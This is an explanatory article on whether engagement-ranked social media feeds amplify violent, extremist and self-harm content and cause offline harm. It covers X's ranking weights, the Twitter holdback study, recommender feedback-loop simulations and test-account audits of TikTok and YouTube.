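# Do social media feeds amplify harmful and violent content, and does that cause harm offline?

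## How feeds are ranked and what counts as amplification

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. Twitter, renamed X in 2023, began with a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In 2016 it moved nearly all its users to a ranked feed, and the other large platforms now use similar feeds. In a ranked feed, an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, usually by predicting which ones each user will engage with. Engagement means any reaction the company can measure, such as watching, liking, commenting or sharing.

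Critics argue that ranking by engagement shows people more harmful content than they would otherwise see, and that some of those people then hurt themselves or others. Harmful content here means violent footage, extremist or hateful material, and posts that encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Critics worry most about vulnerable users, whose age, illness, distress or existing extreme views make harm from such material more likely. Others answer that people who are in despair or drawn to violence seek out this material and would find it whatever their feeds showed them. Bereaved families, regulators and governments have argued the question at inquests and in court.

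### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

No user could look at everything on a platform, so the software first selects a smaller set of candidate posts. According to X's public description of the For You feed, these candidates include posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the platform. Posts from elsewhere are important to the question of harm because they can expose a user to violent videos even if the user has never followed anyone who posts them.

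Filters then remove candidates that the company does not want to recommend. Content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, is separate from ranking but affects it, because a video that moderators have already deleted never gets a score. Some filters remove a post from only some people's feeds. The commentator Peter Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 reading of X's code made with the help of an AI model, that posts X has labelled as insults never reach the For You feeds of people who do not follow the author.

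For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, in a primer for judges published in February 2026, list the behaviour that feeds these estimates: likes and comments, but also scrolling speed, pauses and rewatches. A pause counts as a sign of interest even when it is accidental. (An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members sue companies, paid for the primer. Its account of the mechanics is standard, though its account of the harms comes from one side of the litigation.)

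The system combines the estimates into a single score per post, sorts the posts, adjusts the order for factors such as recency, and shows the highest-ranked posts. Whatever the user does next becomes new training data. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* that what a recommender system learns about a user depends partly on what it learned earlier, because its past selections shaped the behaviour it now learns from.

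### The score

The score is a weighted sum. For every kind of reaction, the system multiplies the predicted probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a share × probability of a share) + …

Suppose post A is a holiday picture and post B is footage of a street beating. The model predicts that a user is more likely to like post A than post B, but more likely to comment on or share post B. The weights given to likes, comments and shares can then determine which post ranks higher.

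| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Post B (violent) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.69 |

With equal weights, the two posts score the same. If a comment counts as much as 15 likes and a share as much as 30, the beating scores three times as high as the holiday picture. The formula has no term for violence, and nobody at the company has to want violence in the feed. The violent post scores higher because the weights favour the reactions that such posts happen to attract.

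Most of what outsiders know about real weights comes from X, the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a reading of the code that X released in August 2026: 0.5 points for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, and 20 for a share made by copying the post's link. If a comment in the invented example is a reply and a share is a copied link, post A scores 0.30 and the violent post B still ranks higher at 0.87, almost three times as much.

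But real formulas also have negative terms, and these can be large. Mick gives X's August weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" as −43.2. Post B leads by 0.57 points, so the lead disappears if the model predicts that this user is 1.3 percentage points more likely to tap "not interested" on the beating than on the holiday picture. The same formula can therefore rank a violent post high for one user and low for another. The result depends on the predicted probabilities, which are not in the published code.

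The weights also change over time, so a measurement of a feed describes only that feed in the months when it was taken. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026 a reply was worth five reposts. Mick records four further changes to the "not interested" weight between August and December 2026, ending at −55.72.

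Researchers disagree with X about how much its code releases reveal. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code a "redacted" version that gives only a pretence of openness. X has since added its filters, model configuration and details of its core ranking system, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that ranking code may reveal little without the posts and user data it runs on. Even with complete code, researchers would still have to examine a feed's output to learn whether it shows people more violence.

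### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means showing a post to more people, or more often, than some stated alternative would have done. As a formula:

amplification = (reach under ranking ÷ reach under the baseline) − 1

Whether ranking amplifies a post depends on the baseline, which is the alternative feed used for comparison. A post might reach 1,500 people under the current algorithm, 1,000 in a chronological feed, and 3,000 under last year's algorithm. The current algorithm then amplifies the post by 50% compared with the chronological feed, but reduces its reach by 50% compared with last year's algorithm. Both figures are correct, so a campaigner and a company lawyer could each accurately cite a different one.

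The best-known use of this measure is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed as a holdback group, so that it could check its own changes against them. By 2020 the group still included nearly two million daily active accounts, and the study compared it with a random 4% of accounts on the ranked feed. It counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, it divided the number of people in the ranked group who saw any tweet from a given set by four times the number in the chronological group, since the ranked group was four times as large, and then subtracted one.

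The tweets came from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, in some cases by more than 200%. In Canada, the increase was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

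That last result is evidence against the idea that Twitter's 2020 algorithm favoured extreme politics as such, but it is weak evidence about harmful content, because tweets from far-right parties' members of parliament are seldom calls to violence. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, had also planned to test hypotheses about abusive and hateful tweets. In June 2020 they chose to study politics first because better outside data existed for classifying politicians, and they published no figures on abuse.

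The paper reports other limits. People in the chronological group followed people in the ranked group, so they received posts that ranking had already helped to spread, which probably shrank the measured differences. Twitter had also used earlier results from the same experiment to adjust its algorithm, so the experiment had partly shaped the ranked feed it was testing. Finally, the experiment removed ranking only from the home timeline, so users in the chronological group still got algorithmic suggestions through search, trends, notifications and emails.

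Two features of the measure matter more for harmful content than they did for politicians. First, it counts people and ignores repetition, so a user who saw one post from a set in a day counts the same as a user who saw forty. For a teenager with an eating disorder, the repetition may be the whole problem. Second, it averages over whatever audience the researcher picks. Suppose a post that encourages starvation reaches 1,000 people under either feed, but ranking raises its reach among people with eating disorders from 20 to 80. Amplification is then zero in the whole population and 300% among people with eating disorders. The definition lets researchers restrict the audience, as Huszár and colleagues did by country, but researchers usually don't know which users are vulnerable.

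When posts from several accounts are pooled, their measured amplification also depends on how much their audiences overlap. Imagine two accounts that each reach 100 people chronologically and 150 under ranking, a gain of 50%. If both reach the same 100 people chronologically but their ranked audiences do not overlap, their combined reach rises from 100 to 300, a gain of 200%. If instead their chronological audiences do not overlap and their ranked audiences are identical, combined reach falls from 200 to 150. Huszár and colleagues saw this problem in their own data. Amplification differed between parties when they pooled each party's tweets, but they found no significant link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians.

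The percentages above describe Twitter's ranking system in 2020. The platform, renamed X, now ranks posts with a model built on Grok, its sister company's language model. Later experiments have tested newer feeds, on X and elsewhere, and measured outcomes more closely related to harm.

### The case against the word

Stray and colleagues accept the Twitter comparison but doubt that it applies to other platforms, and they conclude that amplification is "not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems". Twitter was built around a chronological feed, so that feed is a plausible baseline. YouTube was not, and a list of every new video in upload order would be useless. Several of the 21 authors worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, which have an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the argument without trusting them.

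One way around the missing baseline is to compare a type of content's share of the feed with its share of everything available. Stray and colleagues show why this is misleading. Suppose violent clips are 2% of all posts and 4% of what users see, an amplification of 100%. Spammers then flood the platform until violent clips are 8% of all posts and 6% of what users see. By this measure, the algorithm now suppresses violent clips by 25%, even though their share of what users see has risen by 50%.

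Even where a chronological feed makes sense, it isn't neutral. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) notes that it favours accounts that post constantly, has no defence against spam, and can carry more borderline content than a ranked feed. A company that switched to a chronological feed, as many critics ask, could therefore show its users more violence. The paper also found that people who say "amplified" often mean something else. Some mean only that a platform displayed the post. Displaying any post pushes others out because screen space is limited, so by this definition every post in every feed is amplified. Others mean that the user never asked for the post or cannot tell why it appeared, which are complaints about control and transparency rather than reach.

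These objections are decisive against bare statements such as "the algorithm amplifies hate", but they are much weaker against a claim that names its comparison. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani themselves suggest saying that a post had a given percentage more reach in one system than it would have had in another. A claim that ranking caused a death implies that the person would have lived if the company had run the feed differently, so the relevant baseline is a feed that the company could really have run, such as an earlier version or the current one with different weights. The baseline need not be neutral, but it must be specified, and someone has to estimate what the person would have seen in it, including posts that they would have searched for themselves.

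### Four links from a ranking to an injury

Suppose a study did establish that a feed amplified violent videos by 50% over such a baseline. A good deal would still separate that finding from an assault or a suicide. The full causal claim has four links:

1. Ranking changes exposure, so that users see more harmful content than they would have seen under the baseline.
2. The extra exposure reaches a person at risk.
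3. The exposure changes that person's beliefs, mood, intentions or knowledge.
4. The change leads to an offline event that would not otherwise have happened.

Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these. Ranking's effect on exposure is the easiest to study. Researchers can run test accounts that follow a script and record what the platform recommends. These isolate the algorithm's response to known behaviour, but Stray and colleagues object that the scripts do not resemble real users, since a bot may watch videos on only one topic, which would be unusual for a person. A holdback group avoids this problem because it consists of real users randomly assigned to a different feed. In 2021, Knott and colleagues argued that no method then available from outside the companies properly tested causal claims about ranking. In their view, this required experiments that give different groups of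 users different versions of the system, as the companies already do to test their own products.

Test accounts cannot show whether harmful content reaches people at risk, because they are not real users. Data donation can show this at least partly. Volunteers give researchers records of what a platform showed them, and researchers compare these with the volunteers' age, health or opinions. Surveys and companies' internal studies can provide similar evidence. But a link between what people see and how they are doing doesn't establish which caused the other. If depressed teenagers see more self-harm content, the feed may have directed it to them, they may have searched for it, or it may have contributed to their depression. Stray and colleagues make the same point about depression and social media use in general, and add that more data from the platforms may not be enough to settle the question.

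The strongest evidence on whether feeds change the people who use them again comes from experiments, which alter the feed and then measure attitudes, mood or behaviour. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign suicidal teenagers to see self-harm posts, so experiments mostly measure mild changes in ordinary adults over weeks. A null result in that population leaves the effects on the small group of vulnerable users largely untested.

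Offline events such as violence and death are too rare for most experiments to study. If an outcome affects 10 people in 100,000 each year, a three-month experiment with 20,000 participants would record half a case on average. Researchers therefore turn to whole populations. They compare hate-crime counts across towns, or look for natural experiments, in which a chance event such as an internet outage takes the place of random assignment. These studies observe the final event directly, but they tend not to measure the steps between social media use and that event. They also usually measure use of a platform as a whole, so an effect could come from ranking, from private groups, or simply from people being able to reach each other.

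Inquests, public inquiries and trials examine one person closely, sometimes using phone records, to trace what they saw, how they changed and what happened next. They have no comparison, because nobody can observe the same person with a different feed. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm at all, from specific causation, whether it caused this particular harm. Population studies and experiments mainly provide evidence about general causation. A coroner may be convinced about what caused a single death and still be unable to estimate how many others like it there have been.

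## Why ranking for engagement might favour harmful content, and when it would not

The theoretical argument is that ranking by engagement tilts feeds towards harmful content because disturbing material draws attention. A model trained on what people pay attention to would predict high engagement for such material and rank it higher. People would react to what the feed showed them, the company would retrain the model on those reactions, and each feed would narrow over time. Critics call a feed that has narrowed to repetitive content on one theme a filter bubble, and one that also grows more extreme a rabbit hole.

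### Attention near the line

The best-known evidence that disturbing material draws attention is a public admission by Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the company now called Meta. On a press call in November 2018, transcribed by Facebook (2018), he told reporters that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines". In a longer note published the same day and preserved in correspondence of the Dutch health ministry, VWS (2020), he wrote that people engage more with such posts even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. His examples were revealing photographs that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that stop short of hate speech.

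If he was right, banning more content would not solve the problem, because posts just inside the new line would then draw the extra attention. He proposed demotion instead, with Facebook training classifiers to recognise near-banned posts and showing them to fewer people. Suppose a mild post draws reactions from 2% of viewers and a near-banned one from 6%. If Facebook cuts the second post's score to a quarter, it ranks as though it drew 1.5%, and its creator gains nothing by moving closer to the line. But demotion affects only posts that come close to breaking a rule. A dieting video may come nowhere near breaking one and still harm a viewer with an eating disorder.

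Zuckerberg's note contains no engagement figures, and YouTube says in an undated explanation of its own recommendations that it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. YouTube argues that flat-earth videos get few views, but this is weak evidence because views depend partly on how often YouTube recommends a video. Its better evidence is that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos.

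Both companies could be right, because Facebook was describing reactions to individual posts and YouTube was describing total viewing over weeks. A shocking video can attract a click and still make the viewer close the app sooner. The companies also meant different things by "borderline", and YouTube's category consists largely of misinformation.

### What a ranker would learn

What a ranker learns therefore depends on what the company trains it to predict. If it predicts immediate reactions, posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules should do well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, so the most engaged users may not be satisfied. YouTube says it corrects for this by surveying viewers and counting only videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It concedes that someone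 may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. A committed extremist may be just as satisfied with propaganda.

Even a ranker that maximises long-term use could show toxic posts to some people and keep them from others. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) models an algorithm that sets the share of toxic posts in each user's feed to maximise the number of posts that user views, while the user decides how much to view in response. Suppose one person views 100 posts a day in a clean feed and 80 when a tenth of the posts are toxic, while another views 100 in the clean feed and 130 in the toxic one. Of these two feeds, the algorithm would give the first person the clean one and the second person the toxic one. The average user might therefore see little toxic material while the people most drawn to it see a great deal.

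Ranking for engagement can also spread extreme material beyond the people most drawn to it. In the experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), participants preferred items near the top of a list and items that matched their politics, and those with more extreme views engaged more actively. A ranking that rewards active engagement therefore gives people with extreme views more influence over what everyone sees. Compared with a neutral ranking, a personalised one that rewarded engagement increased clicks on extreme content by about 20% among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The material was political, so the result makes it credible that the same mechanism applies to violent footage, but the experiments did not test this.

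### Retraining on its own output

The claim that feeds narrow over time rests on feedback loops. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a simple example. One person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. The recommender happens to show both of them drama first. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more drama and never collects ratings for horror or science fiction. It ends up with a narrower record of both people's tastes, even though those tastes haven't changed.

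Researchers have mostly studied such loops in simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users, adding ten new items at each step. The users had fixed tastes and knew almost exactly how much they would like each item. They chose items by appeal, discounted for lower positions in the list, so an item in tenth place kept only about 16% of its appeal.

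Chaney and colleagues compared four standard recommenders with a random one and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes. They either trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, or retrained them at every step after the tenth. They measured the overlap between similar users' histories as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. After a single training, overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender, then fell back to it. With repeated training, overlap under all four standard recommenders rose above that level and kept growing, without a matching gain in how well the items suited the users.

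This narrowing made users more like each other. It differs from a filter bubble, in which one person's feed narrows to one theme, because people who all watch the same things have no private bubbles. Chaney and colleagues suggest that both effects may come from a recommender relying too heavily on what it has already learned, but they measured only the overlap between users.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with three recommenders, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They explain the feedback loop with an example in which the data hold 1,000 choices of films with an average popularity of 50, and the recommender suggests films averaging 60. If users accept 100 recommendations, the average in the data rises to 50.9, and the recommender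 is then retrained on that data. In the simulation, the recommended films grew steadily more popular, and the variety of films recommended across all users fell. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their starting point than men's did.

The simulated users in this study chose films only by their position in the list, so they could not skip a high-ranked film because they disliked it. The loop also favoured films that were already popular. If self-harm posts and extremist propaganda interest only a minority of users, a similar loop would push them out of most people's feeds.

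Krauth and colleagues then tested whether feedback was the cause. They compared a recommender that learned from reactions to its own recommendations with one that learned from reactions to randomly chosen items, so that any difference between the two was the effect of feedback. In a simulation built from film ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more alike. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' own simulation, recommendations were more alike when the recommender learned from random items. Krauth and colleagues conclude that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. Engineers can also weaken a feedback loop deliberately. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes algorithms that add some guided randomness to find out what else a user might like.

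None of these simulations included harmful content, and all of them kept people's underlying tastes fixed. They can show how a feed might come to misrepresent someone's tastes, but not whether it could give someone a taste for violence, which is a necessary part of the rabbit-hole explanation. Krauth and colleagues cite theoretical work in which feedback loops have undesirable effects on users, but that work assumes that preferences drift.

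### The amplification paradox

By 2022, studies of YouTube seemed to contradict each other. Test accounts that followed its recommendations were shown increasingly extreme videos, but browsing records suggested that real users mostly reached such videos by other routes. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show that the same algorithm could produce both findings.

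The simulation had 600 users, whose politics ranged from left to right, and 600 items on five topics from Far Left to Far Right. Each extreme topic had 75 items, which appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered 20 items at a time using collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories have chosen. After the simulated users had given the system a history of choices based on their tastes, the researchers added two kinds of new user.

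Some newcomers picked at random from whatever the system offered, as a naive test account does. Wherever they started, their recommendations drifted towards both extremes. For those who started with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps, although Far Right items were only 12.5% of the catalogue. This is plausibly because fans of a niche topic have very similar histories, so the system links a newcomer closely to them after one stray click.

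Other newcomers chose according to their tastes. Those who started in the centre were seldom offered extreme items and usually passed over the few that appeared, and the system learned from those choices. Even users who started on the Far Right consumed less Far Right material than if they had chosen freely from the whole catalogue. By that baseline, the recommender reduced the reach of extreme content, and users who wanted more of it would have had to look for it through subscriptions or other websites.

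That baseline assumes a person who can find everything in the catalogue that appeals to them. A distressed teenager might respond strongly to self-harm posts but never think to search for them, so the same recommender could show them far more of these posts than they would otherwise see. The result also depends on most people finding extreme content unattractive. That is reasonable for neo-Nazi lectures but less so for footage of a street fight, which many people will watch if it appears. And the simulated users chose from 20 options, whereas TikTok's main feed plays one video at a time and viewers first decide whether to keep watching.

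Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and describe their work as something like an existence proof. It shows that a test account clicking blindly can find a rabbit hole that few people would go down.

### Demand and supply

Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that much of the demand for extreme videos already existed, independently of recommendations, among people, often young men, who had lost work, social ties or trust in institutions. An earlier version of the argument, quoted by Horta Ribeiro (2019) on his website, held that "the audience already existed" but had been limited by what the media offered. YouTube then made such videos easy to supply. One person with a webcam could produce hours of video, earn money from donations and build a community of loyal viewers.

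Munger and Phillips's main evidence is that viewing of the far-right channels they tracked had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube began demoting such content in January 2019. This counts against the idea that the algorithm was steadily converting moderates. But it does not rule out an effect of ranking, since Munger and Phillips acknowledge that outsiders cannot fully separate viewers' interest from algorithmic promotion. YouTube reports that its 2019 demotion led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Ranking evidently controlled much of that viewing, though some viewers may have found similar videos another way.

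Ranking also affects what creators post. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can raise engagement either by improving a post or by making it more offensive. Adding offence may take a few changed words, while checking facts takes hours, so a metric that rewards both equally encourages creators to choose offence. This incentive has a limit in one of the paper's examples, where users leave the platform if the clickbait outweighs the quality. Munger, in a book on YouTube politics, describes radicalisation as the product of accelerated feedback between audiences and creators. On that view, a platform can make extreme content more common by showing creators what their audiences reward, even if its recommendations never lead moderate viewers to that content.

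### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about ordinary users.

| Theory | Ordinary users | People who already engage with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Near-banned posts draw attention | See more of them, unless the company demotes them or ranks by long-term satisfaction | See more of them |
| Very active users lift extreme posts | See more, because a small group raises the posts' popularity | See more, especially if ranking is also personalised |
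| Retraining narrows feeds | See more of what is already popular, so niche harmful content fades | See more of the one theme they have reacted to, if the loop is personal |
| Amplification paradox | Seldom see or choose it, although blindly clicking test accounts find it | See less than they want, and look elsewhere for the rest |
| Supply and demand | Watch little of it, whatever the ranking | Watch a lot of it, through searches, subscriptions and other sites as well as recommendations |

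An experiment that switched ordinary users to a different feed could therefore count against some of these theories. Finding that people already drawn to harmful content have feeds full of it would be much weaker evidence, because most of the theories allow for that. Even if users already wanted the content, it could still harm them. Someone who searches for self-harm posts because they are already in distress may be worse off for being shown fifty more.

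## What test accounts were shown

To see what TikTok, YouTube, Instagram or X actually recommends, rather than what a simulated recommender could do, researchers run test accounts, a method called a sock-puppet audit. In most audits of TikTok, the feed soon filled with whatever the account lingered on, including videos about depression. Results conflict on whether children's accounts get a safer feed than adults' accounts, and repeating an audit a few years later can give different results.

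### How an audit runs

Researchers usually start with new accounts, because an old account's history would affect its recommendations. They give each account an age and an email address, keep its browser or device separate from the others, and often route its traffic through a server in the country they want to study. Software then controls what the account watches, skips, likes or searches for, and logs every recommended video. Human reviewers or an AI model label the logs afterwards. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, for example, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) had most of their TikTok accounts stay on each video for about seven seconds while a language model judged from a screenshot whether the video concerned mental health. The account then skipped the video or watched for another 25 seconds, depending on its instructions.

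A finding that 10% of one account's feed is harmful is hard to interpret without a control account that differs in only one respect, such as its age or what it watches. Even the feeds of matched accounts diverge by chance. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky et al., 2025) ran two accounts with identical instructions at the same time. Hashtag overlap averaged 10% between a video from one feed and a video from the other, compared with about 20% between two videos from the same feed. An audit with only one account in each group can therefore mistake a chance difference for an effect of the factor it is testing.

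The control also determines what the audit measures. Comparing an account that watches depression videos with one that skips them shows how strongly the feed responds to behaviour, but not what ranking adds over a chronological feed, which Huszár and colleagues measured on Twitter.

### Separating YouTube's algorithm from the viewer

In an early audit, *Recommender Systems and the Amplification of Extremist Content* (2021), Joe Whittaker and colleagues had one YouTube account engage mainly with far-right videos and another mainly with neutral ones. YouTube recommended more extreme content to the far-right account. They found no such effect when they ran the same test on Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

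That design can't separate the algorithm's effect from the viewer's own choices. If a script makes an account watch far-right videos and YouTube then offers more of them, it might be offering more than a real enthusiast would have found alone, or less. The audit can't show which, because it has no record of what such a person would have watched.

In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the viewing histories of real people. For each person, several bots first watched the same videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then kept replaying the person's real choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next suggested video. Any later difference between the bots therefore came from following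 the recommendations instead of the person's choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, on average, people watched more highly partisan videos than bots that followed the recommendations. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. These results fit the amplification paradox.

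The real people had presumably chosen some of their videos from YouTube's suggestions, so the comparison still does not show what people would watch without recommendations. It also concerned political videos watched after YouTube's 2019 changes, so it does not show whether the earlier system radicalised people, as critics had claimed.

Audits since then have turned to YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos much like TikTok's, and their results conflict. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which recommendations that started from Shorts about the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election soon moved to entertainment. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Baker and colleagues that used ten accounts to explore what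 boys and young men see. Anti-feminist, racist and similar material made up 61.5% of the videos on Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. The paper also cites an Australian study in which accounts that liked and followed influencers received increasingly radical videos, especially on Shorts. Both patterns could be real, because viewers of misogynist influencers may share a taste for more of the same, while viewers of a video about a territorial dispute may have little in common except a taste for popular entertainment.

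### Mental health videos on TikTok

Much of the recent work has focused on TikTok because its users choose so little of what they see. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* in 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts and concluded that watch time was central to what TikTok recommended. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot.

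In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) used harmless topics to measure how fast feeds narrow. Between June and August 2024 they ran accounts interested in gaming, food or both, for about a week each. Each account liked and rewatched every video that matched its interest, followed the creator, and skipped other videos after 5% to 10% of their length. TikTok began to recommend markedly more gaming after an average of 66 videos, and more food after 140. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food 52% of the food accounts' feeds.

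Baumann and colleagues had planned a neutral control, but TikTok removed the accounts with no interests, so the researchers relied partly on comparing the gaming and food accounts with each other. In the first five gaming runs, for example, food made up only 2% to 4% of videos. The feeds narrowed substantially but were far from complete filter bubbles. About a third of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about something else, even though those accounts engaged positively with every gaming video they were shown.

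Jamie and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens with mental health, and whether TikTok distinguishes between someone expressing distress and someone looking for help. They ran 30 accounts for seven days in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases about feeling lonely and depressed, and the other half searched for help and advice. Each half contained three groups of five:

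- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for longer and skipped everything else.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched everything else for longer.
- Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

No account liked or followed anything. Each scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, and the study collected 8,727 videos in total. The groups' feeds were similar on the first day but differed from the second day onward. Over the week, mental health videos made up about 45% of the videos shown to engaged accounts, 16% to 20% of those shown to passive accounts and 11% to 13% of those shown to avoidant accounts. The type of search made on the first day hardly affected the share for engaged accounts, which was 45.3% after a search expressing distress and 45.4% after a search for help.

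The searches did affect the mix of videos. Jamie and colleagues called a video potentially harmful if it might normalise harmful behaviour, spread misinformation or make distress worse. Such videos made up 27% of what engaged accounts saw after expressing distress, and 18% after asking for help. The largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning cheerfulness that dismisses real illness. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common, but accounts that had asked for help were also shown them.

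The paper's appendix also gives a harmful share of 42% for videos recommended to engaged accounts when search results are excluded, compared with 22.5% when they are included. These figures cannot both be right, because search results were only about 14 of the roughly 290 videos each account watched. The lower figure fits better with the paper's finding that engaged accounts which had asked for help saw more supportive videos than harmful ones.

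Labelling errors matter more. One person checked the model's labels on a random sample of 100 videos. The model had flagged every mental health video in the sample, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. It flagged 25% of all the videos in the study. If the sample is representative, about 9% of all videos were false alarms, which is roughly 11% of the videos not about mental health. The model flagged 11% to 13% of avoidant accounts' videos, so false alarms could explain nearly all of that. For engaged accounts, they would explain only about 7 of the 45 percentage points.

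The contrast between engaged and avoidant accounts therefore holds, and may be larger than reported. But the conclusion that mental health content persists in the feeds of people who avoid it is much less certain. Jamie and colleagues attribute the persistence to the first day's searches, but every account made such a search, so the study has no control for what a new account would see without one. The model was even less accurate at recognising harmful videos, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed videos and false alarms) of 65%.

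When test accounts spent 25 extra seconds on certain videos and quickly skipped the rest, those videos took up more than twice as much of the feed as they did with passive viewing, even without any likes. A depressed teenager who can't look away from such videos would give TikTok a similar signal. But most teenagers would also stop for music or football, which these accounts never did.

### Minutes to the first harmful video

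Campaign groups have run some of the best-known tests, and they often report how quickly the first harmful video appears. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate set up pairs of TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in four countries. Some usernames referred to weight loss, according to The Independent's *TikTok's 'thermonuclear' algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users*, and the researchers used the accounts to watch and like relevant videos. Eltaher and colleagues report that suicide-related content appeared within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within eight.

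The most widely repeated figure, one harmful video every 39 seconds, comes from *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate's announcement of the report. Eltaher and colleagues describe the same 39 seconds as the interval between videos about mental health and body image, a far broader category that could include a video urging someone to see a doctor.

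The group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, has since published *The Looks Trap*, a 2026 test of "looksmaxxing" content, which encourages boys to improve their appearance, sometimes by dangerous means. According to a news report, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland, then paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. Over two hours of scrolling, they collected 6,781 recommended posts. One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five, according to the group's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

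The time an account takes to reach its first harmful video adds little to the percentage of videos that are harmful. If 10% are harmful, an account will see its first harmful one after ten videos on average. That takes more than three minutes at 20 seconds a video, but only one minute at six seconds. If each *Looks Trap* account scrolled for two hours, it moved on about every six seconds, and saw roughly 75 posts in eight minutes. Quoting a single account's time also favours short times, because the fastest of six accounts will usually be quicker than average.

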